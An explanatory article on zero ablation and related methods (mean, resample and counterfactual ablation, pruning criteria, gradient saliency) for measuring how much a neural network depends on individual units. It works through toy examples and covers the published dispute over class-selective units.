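# Zeroing units to measure their importance in a neural network, compared with other ablation, pruning and saliency methods

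## What zeroing a unit measures

Zeroing, or zero ablation, measures how much a trained neural network depends on one of its internal parts. The experimenter forces the output of a hidden neuron or channel to zero while the network processes a set of inputs, and records how much worse the predictions become. Researchers use the result to explain how a network works and to decide which parts they can delete. Zeroing a unit takes only a few lines of code, and most of the difficulty is in interpreting the result.

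### The parts of a network

A neural network is a chain of *layers*, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and they consist of neurons. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a *weight*, adds the products and a constant (the *bias*), and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. In many networks that function is *ReLU*, which keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output for a given network input is the neuron's *activation*.

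Convolutional networks, which mostly process images, slide a small set of weights across the whole image. This produces a grid of numbers, called a *channel* or feature map, with high values wherever a certain pattern occurs. *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) uses the word *unit* for both a single neuron and a whole feature map. One word is convenient because zeroing works the same way for both, setting either a single number or the entire grid to zero.

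Training adjusts the weights and biases to lower the *loss*, a number that grows with the error of the predictions. It uses the *gradient*, which gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The same calculation also gives this rate for each activation.

A *normalisation layer* rescales activations to a standard size. Some versions compute the scale across all the units in a layer, so zeroing one unit changes the values of the others. In a *transformer*, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to a list of numbers called the *residual stream*, from which later layers take their input. Zeroing a unit inside a layer removes only that unit's contribution to the stream.

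### The score

The score, or *ablation effect*, is a subtraction:

effect of unit *i* = average over inputs of [loss with the activation of unit *i* set to 0 − loss of the intact network]

All the weights keep their trained values. A positive effect means the predictions are worse without the unit, and a negative effect means they are better. When researchers measure accuracy instead of loss, they usually report the drop in accuracy.

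A toy network with one input *x* and three hidden units illustrates the arithmetic. Units A and C both compute ReLU(*x*), and unit B computes ReLU(*x* − 2). The output is A + 2B + 0·C + 1, so C has an outgoing weight of zero. The loss is the squared difference between output and target, and the two test inputs are *x* = 1 with target 1 and *x* = 3 with target 6. At *x* = 3, A is 3 and B is 1, so the output is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 and the loss is 0. At *x* = 1, the output is 2 and the loss is 1.

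| | Output at *x* = 1 (target 1) | Output at *x* = 3 (target 6) | Mean loss | Ablation effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2 | 6 | 0.5 | |
| A zeroed | 1 | 3 | 4.5 | 4 |
| B zeroed | 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 2 |
| C zeroed | 2 | 6 | 0.5 | 0 |

A's effect of 4 is the average of two results. Zeroing A adds 9 to the loss at *x* = 3, but at *x* = 1 it happens to correct the network's error and lowers the loss by 1. Removing a unit from a trained network can also help on some inputs and hurt on others. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, silenced hidden units one at a time in a small classifier of handwritten digits with 94.6% accuracy. Silencing one unit lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, and silencing another lowered it by 44.5. Silencing a third lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but improved recognition of the digit 5 by 5.7 points.

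Averaging accuracy over all classes can also hide a unit's effect almost completely. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) silenced a channel that responds to beds in a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. The effect of ablating a unit therefore depends on the inputs used to measure it, and a report of that effect is incomplete unless it specifies them.

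Researchers often compare two scores by checking whether they put the units in the same order, ignoring the sizes of the scores. The usual measure is Spearman's *rank correlation*, which runs from −1 (reversed order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical order). Without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of units and *d* is the difference between a unit's two ranks. For example, ranking the toy units by the size of their outgoing weights gives B (2), A (1), C (0), while ranking them by ablation effect gives A, B, C. A and B each differ by one rank, so Σ*d*² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5.

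Judging a unit's importance by its weights can be misleading. Mozer and Smolensky's *Skeletonization* gives several reasons why a unit with large outgoing weights may matter little. The effects of its connections can cancel out. The units it feeds may be so close to saturation that extra input hardly changes their output, or they may have weak outgoing connections themselves. And if the unit's activity barely varies, a bias could do the same job.

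### From brain lesions to hidden units

The reasoning behind zeroing comes from neuroscience. The French physician Pierre Flourens removed parts of animals' brains and observed what the animals could no longer do. Without the cerebellum, they lost coordination and balance (*How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?*). Paul Broca and Carl Wernicke later traced specific impairments in patients to local brain damage. In the twentieth century, Brenda Milner and colleagues studied the patient H.M., who could hardly form new memories after surgeons removed parts of his medial temporal lobe, mainly the hippocampus. Genon, Reid and colleagues (2018), in *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, describe lesion evidence as a benchmark for other methods because it is causal, but note that a patient may have had deficits before the lesion and that the brain adapts to damage.

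An artificial network avoids both problems because the experimenter can run the same network on the same inputs with and without the unit, and nothing adapts in between. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) lesioned every neuron and connection of a small network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders, keeping its weights fixed throughout.

Researchers began removing units from neural networks in the late 1980s to make the networks smaller. Mozer and Smolensky defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without it minus the error with it, and removed the least relevant units. They were surprised by how often a network still met its performance criterion after losing a hidden unit, even without further training.

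Thirty years later, the same operation became a tool for studying what individual units do in image networks. In *Understanding the role of individual units in a deep neural network* (2020), Bau and colleagues found that switching small sets of units on or off in a network that generates scenes made objects appear in the pictures or vanish from them. Recent work applies ablation to language models, often with a broader definition of a unit. In one model studied in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026), the ablated unit is an entire "expert", one of 64 subnetworks from which a router selects eight for each token. The score is the change in accuracy on BLiMP, a test built from pairs of minimally different sentences.

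*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) also used BLiMP. Ablating the 0.5% of units most closely tied to syntax lowered performance by 5.34%, compared with 0.97% for the same number of random units. When 5% of units were ablated, the drops were 15.17% for the syntax units and 12.72% for random ones, so most of the damage at that scale depended little on which units were chosen.

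### What the score is a claim about

An ablation effect measures how much a trained network, otherwise unchanged, relies on a unit's output for the inputs tested. Li and Janson (2024) make this condition explicit in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, where their general definition allows the altered model to differ from the original only in the value of the component under test. Dependence is easy to confuse with other claims that sound similar but need separate evidence.

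A unit can carry information even if zeroing it has no effect. In the toy network, C carries exactly as much information about *x* as A does, and any positive *x* can be recovered from C's activation. Its ablation effect is zero because nothing downstream uses it. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues compared information with ablation effects in trained image classifiers. They gave each unit a class selectivity index, which is 0 if the unit's average activity is the same for every class and 1 if the unit is active for only one class. The rank correlation between selectivity and the rise in loss after zeroing was 0.095 in a small digit network and −0.428 in a convolutional network for small photographs. Mutual information, which also reflects partial information about many classes, was generally a poor predictor too.

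Zhou and colleagues replied the same year that this holds only for overall accuracy, and that selectivity did predict the largest drop in accuracy that removing a unit caused in any single class. Together, the results suggest that a unit's information about a class is a fair guide to how much the network depends on the unit for that class, but a bad guide to how much it depends on the unit in general. A similar difference appears in language models. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) contrasts a ranking of neurons by how strongly they fire for a language with a gradient-based ranking of how much perturbing them changes the loss. The rankings differ because a neuron can be highly active for Chinese even if the model's performance on Chinese doesn't depend on it.

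Zeroing a unit doesn't show whether that unit is sufficient. The toy network depends on B, with an effect of 2, but keeping B and zeroing both other units gives a mean loss of 4.5, nine times that of the intact network. Genon and colleagues recount that neuroscientists once hoped to use lesions to identify the regions necessary for a task and brain imaging to identify those sufficient for it. They had to give up this hope because different neural systems can produce the same behaviour, so there may be no region that is both necessary and sufficient. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) makes the related point that ablating only some of the relevant units in a language model can harm performance. A set of units found through the damage it causes may therefore be only part of the mechanism.

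A network that depends on a unit may still be able to learn to do without it. In the toy network, A has the largest ablation effect of the three units, yet deleting it and raising C's outgoing weight from 0 to 1 restores every output. Meyes and colleagues found something close to this in 2019 in VGG-19, a large image classifier. In separate tests, they removed a quarter of the channels from each of the two layers where ablation hurt most. A single pass of retraining brought top-five accuracy, the share of images whose correct class is among the network's top five guesses, back to within one percentage point of the original. After repeated rounds, with about 80% of a layer's channels gone, the gap was still under four points. Clinicians face the same ambiguity. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* raises the question of whether a brain region still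 counts as "necessary" if the symptoms last only until surviving circuitry takes over. The zeroing score, by definition, describes the network before any such adaptation.

The effect of zeroing a unit can overstate how much the network depends on it, because the zero may push later layers into states that never occurred in training and so do harm unrelated to the unit's importance. It can also understate that dependence, because other units may compensate for the missing one. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025), masking several important neurons one at a time had negligible effects on language models, but masking the whole critical set at once made the models collapse.

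### Explaining a network and shrinking it

Explaining a network and shrinking it can require different scores, even when both start from ablation effects. Deleting the bed channel lowers average accuracy by 0.2 points, so it is a good candidate for removal if an engineer cares about average accuracy, but it may be among the most interesting units in the layer to a researcher who wants to know how the network recognises bedrooms. Zeroing reproduces the condition the engineer cares about, because a deleted unit contributes nothing. The researcher wants to know what the unit's information was worth, so any harm from the zero itself contaminates the measurement. The engineer will also usually retrain the smaller network and can accept damage that retraining repairs, but retraining leaves the researcher with a different network from the one that needed explaining.

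Three families of methods are closely related to zeroing, but each measures something slightly different. Ablation with other replacement values sets the unit to, for instance, its average activation instead of zero. This measures what the network loses when the unit's activation no longer depends on the current input, rather than when the unit is turned off. In the toy network, A averages 2 over the two inputs, and using 2 instead of 0 halves its measured effect, from 4 to 2.

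*Pruning criteria* are scores for choosing which units to delete with the least loss of performance. Because measuring every ablation effect takes a full pass through the data for each unit, many criteria are substitutes that need less computation. Some use only the weights. A common choice is the sum of a unit's absolute weights, which Zhou and colleagues found tracked both the overall drop in accuracy and the largest drop in a single class.

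*Gradient saliency* measures how fast the output or the loss would change if an activation moved slightly from its current value. One backward pass computes this for every unit, which takes far less compute than zeroing them in turn. Li and Janson object that such a score is inherently local and can misrepresent a component's importance in a highly nonlinear model. The toy network has this problem at *x* = 3. Its prediction there is exact, so the squared error is at its minimum and its slope with respect to each of the three units is zero, but zeroing A adds 9 to the loss.

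## Choosing the unit, the point of intervention and the outcome

Two researchers can zero the same unit in the same network and still disagree about its importance if one zeroes it before a normalisation layer and the other after, or if one records the loss and the other the accuracy. Each of these choices can change the ranking of units.

### Which part to score

Ablation also works on parts smaller or larger than a unit. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) ranks all the individual weights in a network by absolute value, splits the ranking into intervals and measures how much of the accuracy each interval accounts for.

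An experimenter can also remove a *direction*, a fixed mixture of several units' activations. In 2018, Zhou and colleagues used random directions to check whether single units deserve special attention. They randomly rotated a layer's activations, set one coordinate to zero and reversed the rotation. The rotation and its inverse cancel out, so any damage comes from the zeroed coordinate. In late layers of two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet18, removing a unit reduced accuracy on single classes more than removing a random direction did, but the difference in overall accuracy was very small.

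### Where the zero goes in

An experimenter can zero either a neuron's weighted sum or its output after the nonlinear function. With ReLU the choice makes no difference, because ReLU(0) is 0. Persand, Anderson and Gregg (2022), in *Domino Saliency Metrics*, note that the same holds for GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, and for pooling layers, which shrink a feature map by keeping the largest or average value in each patch. It doesn't hold for the sigmoid, which maps any sum to a value between 0 and 1. Zeroing a sigmoid neuron's sum makes it output 0.5 for every input.

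Another common way to ablate a unit is to delete its incoming weights, but this leaves its bias active. Suppose we add a fourth unit, D, to the toy network, with an incoming weight of 0, a bias of 3 and an outgoing weight of 1. D outputs 3 on every input, and we cancel this by lowering the constant in the network's output from 1 to −2. Deleting D's incoming weight changes nothing, so D has an effect of 0 and ranks below A (4) and B (2). Zeroing D's activation shifts the outputs from 2 and 6 to −1 and 3. This raises the mean loss from 0.5 to 6.5, so D has an effect of 6 and ranks first.

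A unit's bias can keep it active after its incoming weights are deleted. Meyes and colleagues could safely delete incoming weights in their digit classifier because they had trained it without biases. Zhou and colleagues set each unit's bias to 0 along with its weights. Morcos and colleagues avoided the problem by overwriting the activations directly.

*Batch normalisation*, a layer common in convolutional networks, creates a less obvious version of the same problem. It often sits between the weighted sum and the ReLU. In a trained network, it uses a stored mean and standard deviation for each channel, plus a learned scale and shift:

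output = scale × (input − running mean) / standard deviation + shift

If a channel has scale 1, shift 0, running mean −3 and standard deviation 1.5, and the experimenter zeroes it before this layer, the layer outputs 1 × (0 − (−3)) / 1.5 + 0 = 2. The channel's average input of −3 would have produced 0, so 2 is unusually high, two standard deviations above the mean. The ReLU leaves the 2 unchanged, so the next layer receives this high value at every position of every image, even though the experimenter meant to switch the channel off.

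Persand and colleagues warn that batch normalisation may not keep a zero map at zero unless its bias is also zero. In the example, the learned shift is already 0 and the 2 comes from the running mean, so the layer's whole constant, shift − scale × running mean / standard deviation, has to be zero. Zeroing the channel after the ReLU is simpler, though setting both the scale and the shift to 0 also works. Setting only the scale to 0 leaves the shift, as happens in pruning methods that Li and Janson describe. In those methods the remaining constant is useful because training has adjusted it to reduce the pruned network's loss.

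This detail affects how to read some published results. Meyes and colleagues set filters' weights and biases to 0 in a VGG-19 with batch normalisation, and Zhou and colleagues did the same in ResNet18, which also has batch normalisation. If the normalisation layers kept their trained parameters, some of the zeroed channels still output a constant instead of zero. This problem doesn't affect the result for the bed channel in the previous section, because that version of AlexNet had no batch normalisation.

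Many networks have *skip connections*, which add a layer's input to its output. Zeroing a channel before the addition removes only that layer's contribution, while zeroing it afterwards also removes what earlier layers contributed to that channel. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) reports that, in a vision transformer, ablating features of the residual stream (the running sum carried by the skip connections) had a larger overall effect than ablating neurons inside the layers. One would expect this, because those neurons' activations don't include the stream.

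### The whole map or one position

With a channel, the experimenter can zero the whole grid, to test whether the network's output depends on the pattern anywhere in the image, or a single cell, to test whether it depends on the pattern at that position. The effects of zeroing single cells don't generally add up to the effect of zeroing the whole grid. Suppose a channel has activations of 5 and 4 at neighbouring positions, and the next layer passes on only the larger. Zeroing the 5 lowers the result by 1, and zeroing the 4 changes nothing, but zeroing both lowers it by 5.

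Bau and colleagues showed in 2020 that the effect of changing units can depend heavily on position, although they switched units on instead of zeroing them. In a network that generates pictures of churches, they forced 20 units associated with doors to high values at one location at a time. Doors appeared readily on buildings, especially where there was already a window, but almost never in trees or the sky. A score for the whole map would average over these locations. Experimenters face a similar choice with language models, where they can zero a neuron at every word of a text or at only one.

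### What to measure

Loss and accuracy can rank units differently because accuracy changes only when the network's answer changes. Suppose that in a two-class problem, zeroing unit P lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.9 to 0.6 on every image. Every answer stays correct, so accuracy doesn't change, but the loss (minus the natural logarithm of that probability) rises from 0.11 to 0.51. Zeroing unit Q affects only one image in a hundred, lowering the probability from 0.51 to 0.49 and making the answer wrong. Accuracy therefore ranks Q above P, even though zeroing P raises the loss far more.

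Loss is therefore better for detecting the small effects of single units, but it can become too large to be convenient when the damage is severe. Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020), in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, used loss when they deleted one unit at a time, and it changed by roughly half a percent. When they deleted many units together, the loss rose by more than 1,000%, and they switched to top-five accuracy, which changes less.

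An experimenter can also measure accuracy on a single class, but has to decide whether to count false alarms, which are images of other classes that the network assigns to that class. Zhou and colleagues measured the share of a class's own images that the network classified correctly, so a network that labels every picture "bedroom" would score 100% on bedrooms. Bau and colleagues instead tested how well the network could tell one class from all the others, weighting the two groups equally so that guessing scores 50%.

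For language models, researchers often compare two candidate answers. The model gives each possible next word a raw score, called a *logit*, and converts the scores into probabilities. The *logit difference* is the score of the correct answer minus the score of a wrong one. It can reveal shifts too small to change the model's answer, but not effects that move both scores equally.

Probabilities are harder to compare across inputs. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The guide recommends continuous measures such as the logit difference for exploring a model, and describes right-or-wrong measures as well suited to confirming a hypothesis.

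*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) studied how GPT-2 XL recalls facts and found that results differed depending on whether the outcome was measured by probability or logit difference. The experiments used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another instead of zeroing them. The last token of a fact's subject appeared more important when measured by probability. Its relative effect was 4.33 by probability and 1.22 by logit difference with one way of corrupting the prompt, and 1.74 and 0.77 with another. The paper also argues that probability can miss components that make the correct answer less likely, because a probability already close to zero can barely fall.

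All these outcomes require a correct answer to compare with. An alternative is to measure how far the output moves from the intact network's output. This distance is zero for the intact network and can't be negative, so removing a unit can never appear to help. In the toy network at *x* = 1, zeroing A corrects an error and moves the output from 2 to 1. A's effect on the loss is −1, the lowest of the three original units, but the squared distance between the new and intact outputs is 1, the highest. Distance is more suitable for explaining everything the network computes, including its mistakes, while loss is more suitable for finding what makes it perform well. Li and Janson concede that there may be no rigorous way to show that any one method of combining effects into a measure of importance is correct.

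### Signed, absolute and squared effects

The experimenter also has to decide how to combine the effects on different inputs. A *signed* average lets positive and negative effects cancel. An *absolute* average drops the minus signs first, and a *squared* average also gives extra weight to large effects. Three invented units, each tested on two inputs, come out in a different order under each rule:

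| Unit | Effects on the two inputs | Signed mean | Mean absolute effect | Mean squared effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | +5, −5 | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| Q | +4, +4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| R | +7, 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 24.5 |

The signed mean is the right choice for measuring how deleting a unit would change average performance. The absolute and squared means measure how much the deletion changes the results in either direction, so P ranks first on both even though deleting it would leave the average loss unchanged. P scores 5 if the experimenter removes the signs before averaging, but 0 if the experimenter removes them afterwards.

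Setting negative effects to zero, or leaving them out of a table, loses information. Noise makes the measured effects of a useless unit scatter around zero from one sample of images to the next, so discarding the negative values makes the unit look slightly useful. Negative values can also reflect real effects. In one layer of AlexNet, Kanda and colleagues found 597 units that were more selective than the median and whose removal lowered the overall loss. Removing one of these units typically raised the loss on its preferred category and lowered it on the others. The negative totals therefore came from units that helped with one category but hurt performance on the rest.

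### The dispute over class-selective units

The choice of outcome largely explains why Morcos and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues disagreed in 2018 about *class-selective* units, which respond mainly to one class. Morcos and colleagues zeroed units one at a time in a classifier of handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network for small photographs (CIFAR-10) and a 50-layer network for larger ones (ImageNet). They recorded the change in test loss over all classes and compared it with each unit's selectivity:

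selectivity = (mean activation on the favourite class − mean on the other classes) / (sum of the two means)

A unit with an average activation of 3 on the class that activates it most and 1 on the others has a selectivity of (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. The rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage done by removing it was 0.095 in the MNIST network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective units also did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

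In the two convolutional networks, selectivity rose from early to late layers, and zeroing did more damage in early layers. Pooling all the layers would therefore tend to produce a negative correlation between selectivity and damage even if selectivity made no difference within any layer, so Morcos and colleagues also calculated the correlation layer by layer. Early layers accounted for most of the negative relationship, and later layers showed none. The researchers concluded that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that explaining networks through such units could be misleading.

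Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy separately for each class in AlexNet and ResNet18, which they trained on ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object) and Places (365 kinds of scene). For each unit they removed, they recorded the drop in overall accuracy and the largest drop in any one class. In the three AlexNet layers they plotted, the overall drop stayed below 1%. In the last convolutional layer, however, more than half of the units each lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 percentage points when removed. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. A unit's selectivity predicted this largest single-class drop.

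The measurements hardly conflict. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that zeroing more selective units tends to reduce overall accuracy less. But overall accuracy is an average across classes, so it can hide large losses in a few of them. With 365 equally common classes, even the 50-point loss on waterfalls lowers overall accuracy by only 50/365, or 0.14 points. The disagreement is about whether a unit that matters greatly to a few classes counts as important, and the answer depends on whether the aim is to shrink the network or to explain it.

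The class-by-class result may partly reflect noise. The largest of 365 drops in class accuracy will usually be above zero even for a useless unit, because some class loses a few images by chance. Places has 200 test images per class, so one image changes a class's accuracy by half a percentage point. ImageNet has 50, so one image changes it by two points. Noise of this size can't explain a 50-point drop, but it could explain many of the small ones. Selectivity is also an imprecise guide to which class most depends on a unit. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's selectivity for each class, which class would lose the most accuracy when the unit was removed. On networks it hadn't seen, the classifier was right for 38% of units, which is much better than guessing among 365 classes.

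In 2020, Bau and colleagues used a more reliable design. They ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier by how much removing each one hurt recognition of a particular class in the training images. They then zeroed sets of the top-ranked units and tested the network on new images, so chance effects in the ranking couldn't inflate the result. For the ski resort class, the four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

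| Units zeroed | Telling ski resorts from other scenes (chance 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| Top 20 for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing only the top four units lowered ski-resort accuracy to 64.0%. Across the 365 classes, removing each class's top 20 units lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6%.

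These results support Zhou and colleagues' claim that recognising a class can depend on a few units, but they don't show that the selectivity index would find those units, because Bau and colleagues chose them by their measured effects. Bau and colleagues also found that the units with the clearest visual meaning tended to be important to many classes, while units important to one class or none were harder to interpret. A unit that detects snow can help the network recognise ski resorts, glaciers and mountain paths, so its class selectivity may be modest.

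Later studies mostly supported both sets of measurements. Kanda and colleagues calculated rank correlations between selectivity and the rise in loss, and found values of −0.43 and −0.09 in two layers of AlexNet and −0.32 and −0.10 in the corresponding layers of VGG-19. They separated the effect on a unit's own category from the effect on the others, which explains how the overall correlation can be negative even though selective units are useful. But they found the negative correlation in late layers, where Morcos and colleagues had found none, and suggested that differences in architecture or training might be responsible.

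Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, also found that the effect of zeroing channels depended on depth. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, they zeroed more and more channels, either starting with the most class-selective or in random order. Removing selective channels did less harm than removing random ones in the early and middle parts of the network, but more harm in the last part, as one might expect of layers that produce the classification. Selective channels in the earlier parts also mattered more during the first rounds of training than later on. Ranadive and colleagues concluded that the selective channels left in a finished network are largely remnants of that early phase.

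Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, objected to relying on ablation to study selectivity. Removing a unit shows how a network that learned to use it performs without it, but not whether the network needed to learn selective units. They therefore added a term to the training loss that rewarded or penalised selectivity. In an 18-layer network for small photographs, reducing average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. In a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only about 2%. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tested.

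This is good evidence that image classifiers can do without much of their selectivity. It doesn't refute Zhou and colleagues, because Leavitt and Morcos trained new networks and measured overall accuracy.

Recent experiments often measure damage to particular classes and include a control. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) zeroed 26 neurons that an audio model uses for both classical music and jazz, and found that this affected genre classification more than zeroing randomly chosen neurons did. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* compared the damage to a target class with the damage to another class picked at random. Both controls help separate units that matter for a particular class from units whose removal harms the network in general.

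## Choosing the value that replaces the activation

Ablating a unit means replacing its activation with another value. Researchers use zero, averages, activations from other inputs, noisy activations and fitted constants. The choice determines which part of the unit's contribution the ablation removes, and it can change which of two units appears more important.

### Six replacement values

In the table below, *a*(*x*) is the unit's activation on input *x*, and *D* is a *reference set* of inputs that the experimenter chooses. The score is still the ablation effect, whichever value replaces the activation.

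| Method | Value that replaces *a*(*x*) | What the experimenter needs | What the effect measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Only the test inputs | What the unit adds compared with no output at all |
| Mean ablation | The average of *a*(*x*′) over all *x*′ in *D* | A reference set | The loss when the unit outputs its average level on every input |
| Resample ablation | *a*(*x*′) for a randomly drawn *x*′ in *D* | A reference set and several draws per input | The average loss when the unit responds to some other input |
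| Counterfactual ablation | *a*(π(*x*)), where π(*x*) is an edited copy of *x* | A matching copy of every input | How much the network relies on the unit for the edited detail |
| Gaussian noise | *a*(*x*) + ε, where ε is a random number from a bell curve around 0 | A noise level | How sensitive the network is to errors in the activation |
| Optimal ablation | The constant *c* with the lowest average loss over *D* | A reference set and a search for *c* | The least the network can lose when the unit stops responding to the input |

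Zeroing removes the unit's whole output, both its usual level and its variation from input to input. Mean and resample ablation delete information that varies across the reference set but preserve information that is constant across it, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. A researcher can therefore use these two methods to study one narrow language task without disrupting the model's general handling of grammar.

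Mean and resample ablation are easy to confuse, but they average different things, as McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Hydra Effect*. For mean ablation, the experimenter averages the unit's activations and runs the network with that single value. For resample ablation, the experimenter runs the network with one borrowed activation at a time and averages the resulting losses. Each borrowed activation is a value the unit actually produces, but the results are noisy. McGrath and colleagues drew activations from 15 other prompts when they ablated layers of a language model with 7 billion parameters. Averaged over the prompts, this removed nearly all of the ablated layer's direct contribution to the answer, but the effects varied a lot from prompt to prompt.

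An activation taken from another input can also push the network towards a specific wrong answer. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, a blog post that accompanies the paper by Miller and colleagues, gives an example in which a language model must choose which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean ablation reduced accuracy to 33%, which is chance level. Resample ablation reduced it to 0% because it steered the model towards a different sport.

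Counterfactual ablation, the most selective method, replaces an activation with the one the network produces on an edited copy of the prompt. Li and Janson describe its use on GPT-2 small, an early language model, with prompts such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18", which the model should continue with a later year. The edited copy changes the first year to 1801, which makes every continuation valid. The rest of the sentence stays the same, so the replacement activations keep everything about the prompt except the detail under study.

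The original and the copy have to line up word for word, which is often impossible. Adding "not" to "Paris is a city" moves every later word by one position, so the activations borrowed for those words would come from the wrong words. Someone also has to design suitable copies for each new task.

Li and Janson add Gaussian noise to the component's own value, as in the table. McGrath and colleagues instead add it to the network's input and use the resulting activation. Both versions preserve some of the original information, and the amount depends on the noise level. Adding equally strong noise to every unit can also make the scores meaningless. If a unit feeds the output directly with weight *w*, noise with variance σ² produces a mean squared change of *w*²σ² in the output, regardless of the unit's normal activity, so the scores only rank units by the size of their weights. The noise should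 therefore be scaled to each unit's variability, as Morcos and colleagues did in 2018 when they perturbed all units at once.

*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) replaces the activation with another constant, the unit's most common activation, because the activations of many neurons cluster around one value. If a unit's activation is zero on most inputs, this is the same as zeroing it.

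### How the ranking can reverse

A new toy network has two units, again called A and B, that each feed the output with a weight of 2. The four test inputs are photographs of kitchens. A's activations are 4, 5, 5 and 6, and B's are 0, 0, 0 and 4. The outcome is the mean squared change in the output.

| | Changes in output | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|
| A set to zero | −8, −10, −10, −12 | 102 |
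| B set to zero | 0, 0, 0, −8 | 16 |
| A set to its mean, 5 | +2, 0, 0, −2 | 2 |
| B set to its mean, 1 | +2, +2, +2, −6 | 12 |

Zeroing makes A look more than six times as important as B, and mean ablation makes B look six times as important as A.

The reason is a short piece of algebra. Replacing an activation *a* with a constant *c* changes the output by *w*(*c* − *a*). If μ is the unit's mean, the distance *a* − *c* is the sum of two parts, (*a* − μ) and (μ − *c*). Squaring the sum gives the square of each part plus a cross term, 2(*a* − μ)(μ − *c*). The cross term averages to zero because deviations from a mean cancel out. This leaves:

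mean squared change = *w*² × [variance + (μ − *c*)²]

Zeroing sets *c* to 0, so the effect is *w*² × (variance + μ²). Mean ablation sets *c* to μ, which reduces the effect to *w*² × variance. A has a variance of 0.5 and a squared mean of 25, so its mean accounts for 100 of its 102 points under zeroing. B has a variance of 3 and a squared mean of 1. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) similarly splits the output of language-model components into a reference mean and the deviation from it. Zeroing removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation.

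A acts almost like a bias, since it adds about 10 to the output for every kitchen. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) repeats a warning by the researcher Neel Nanda about this situation in *attention heads*, the parts of a transformer that move information from one word to another. If a head always adds a value such as 100 to the residual stream, zeroing it can badly harm the model even though the head's output doesn't depend on the input. The paper therefore used mean ablation on the first-layer heads of a small transformer, with means from 1,000 samples. The squared error rose only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, and the paper concluded that these heads were comparatively unimportant. That conclusion relies on the absolute size of the error, since the error doubled.

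The formula also shows why Miller and colleagues describe the zero point as arbitrary. Suppose we subtract 5 from A's activation in the toy network and add 10 to the output's constant to compensate. The network's outputs stay the same, but A's activations are now −1, 0, 0 and 1, and the effect of zeroing A falls from 102 to 2. Mean ablation has an effect of 2 in both versions. This objection is weaker for ReLU units than for attention heads, because zero is a ReLU unit's natural "off" state and a value it often takes, while an attention head has no comparable state.

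### Naming the reference set

A description of mean ablation is incomplete unless it names the inputs used to compute the mean. Suppose A responds to indoor scenes in general and averages only 1 over a large collection of photographs. Using that mean for the four kitchens gives an effect of 4 × (0.5 + 4²) = 66, instead of the 2 obtained with the kitchen mean. Replacing A with the kitchen mean measures how much the network uses A to tell one kitchen from another. Using the broader mean also counts what A contributes to every kitchen, which may include evidence that the picture shows a kitchen.

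The same issue came up in the comments on the blog post *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*. The post had presented zero ablation as the way to include a language model's decision to output a name, and mean ablation as the way to exclude it. A commenter said that means taken over ordinary web text, rather than over prompts that all require a name, should work just as well as zeros. The response was that this was correct and the original wording had been imprecise.

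The reference set also has to be large enough. The post describes a new test of a published *circuit*, a set of components that researchers believe performs a particular task. The original researchers had replaced every activation outside the circuit with a mean and reported that the circuit preserved 87% of the model's preference for the correct answer. In the new test, this figure rose as more prompts went into the means, reaching 87% with about four. According to the post, a mean over a few prompts still pushes the model towards particular wrong answers, while a mean over many prompts only removes information.

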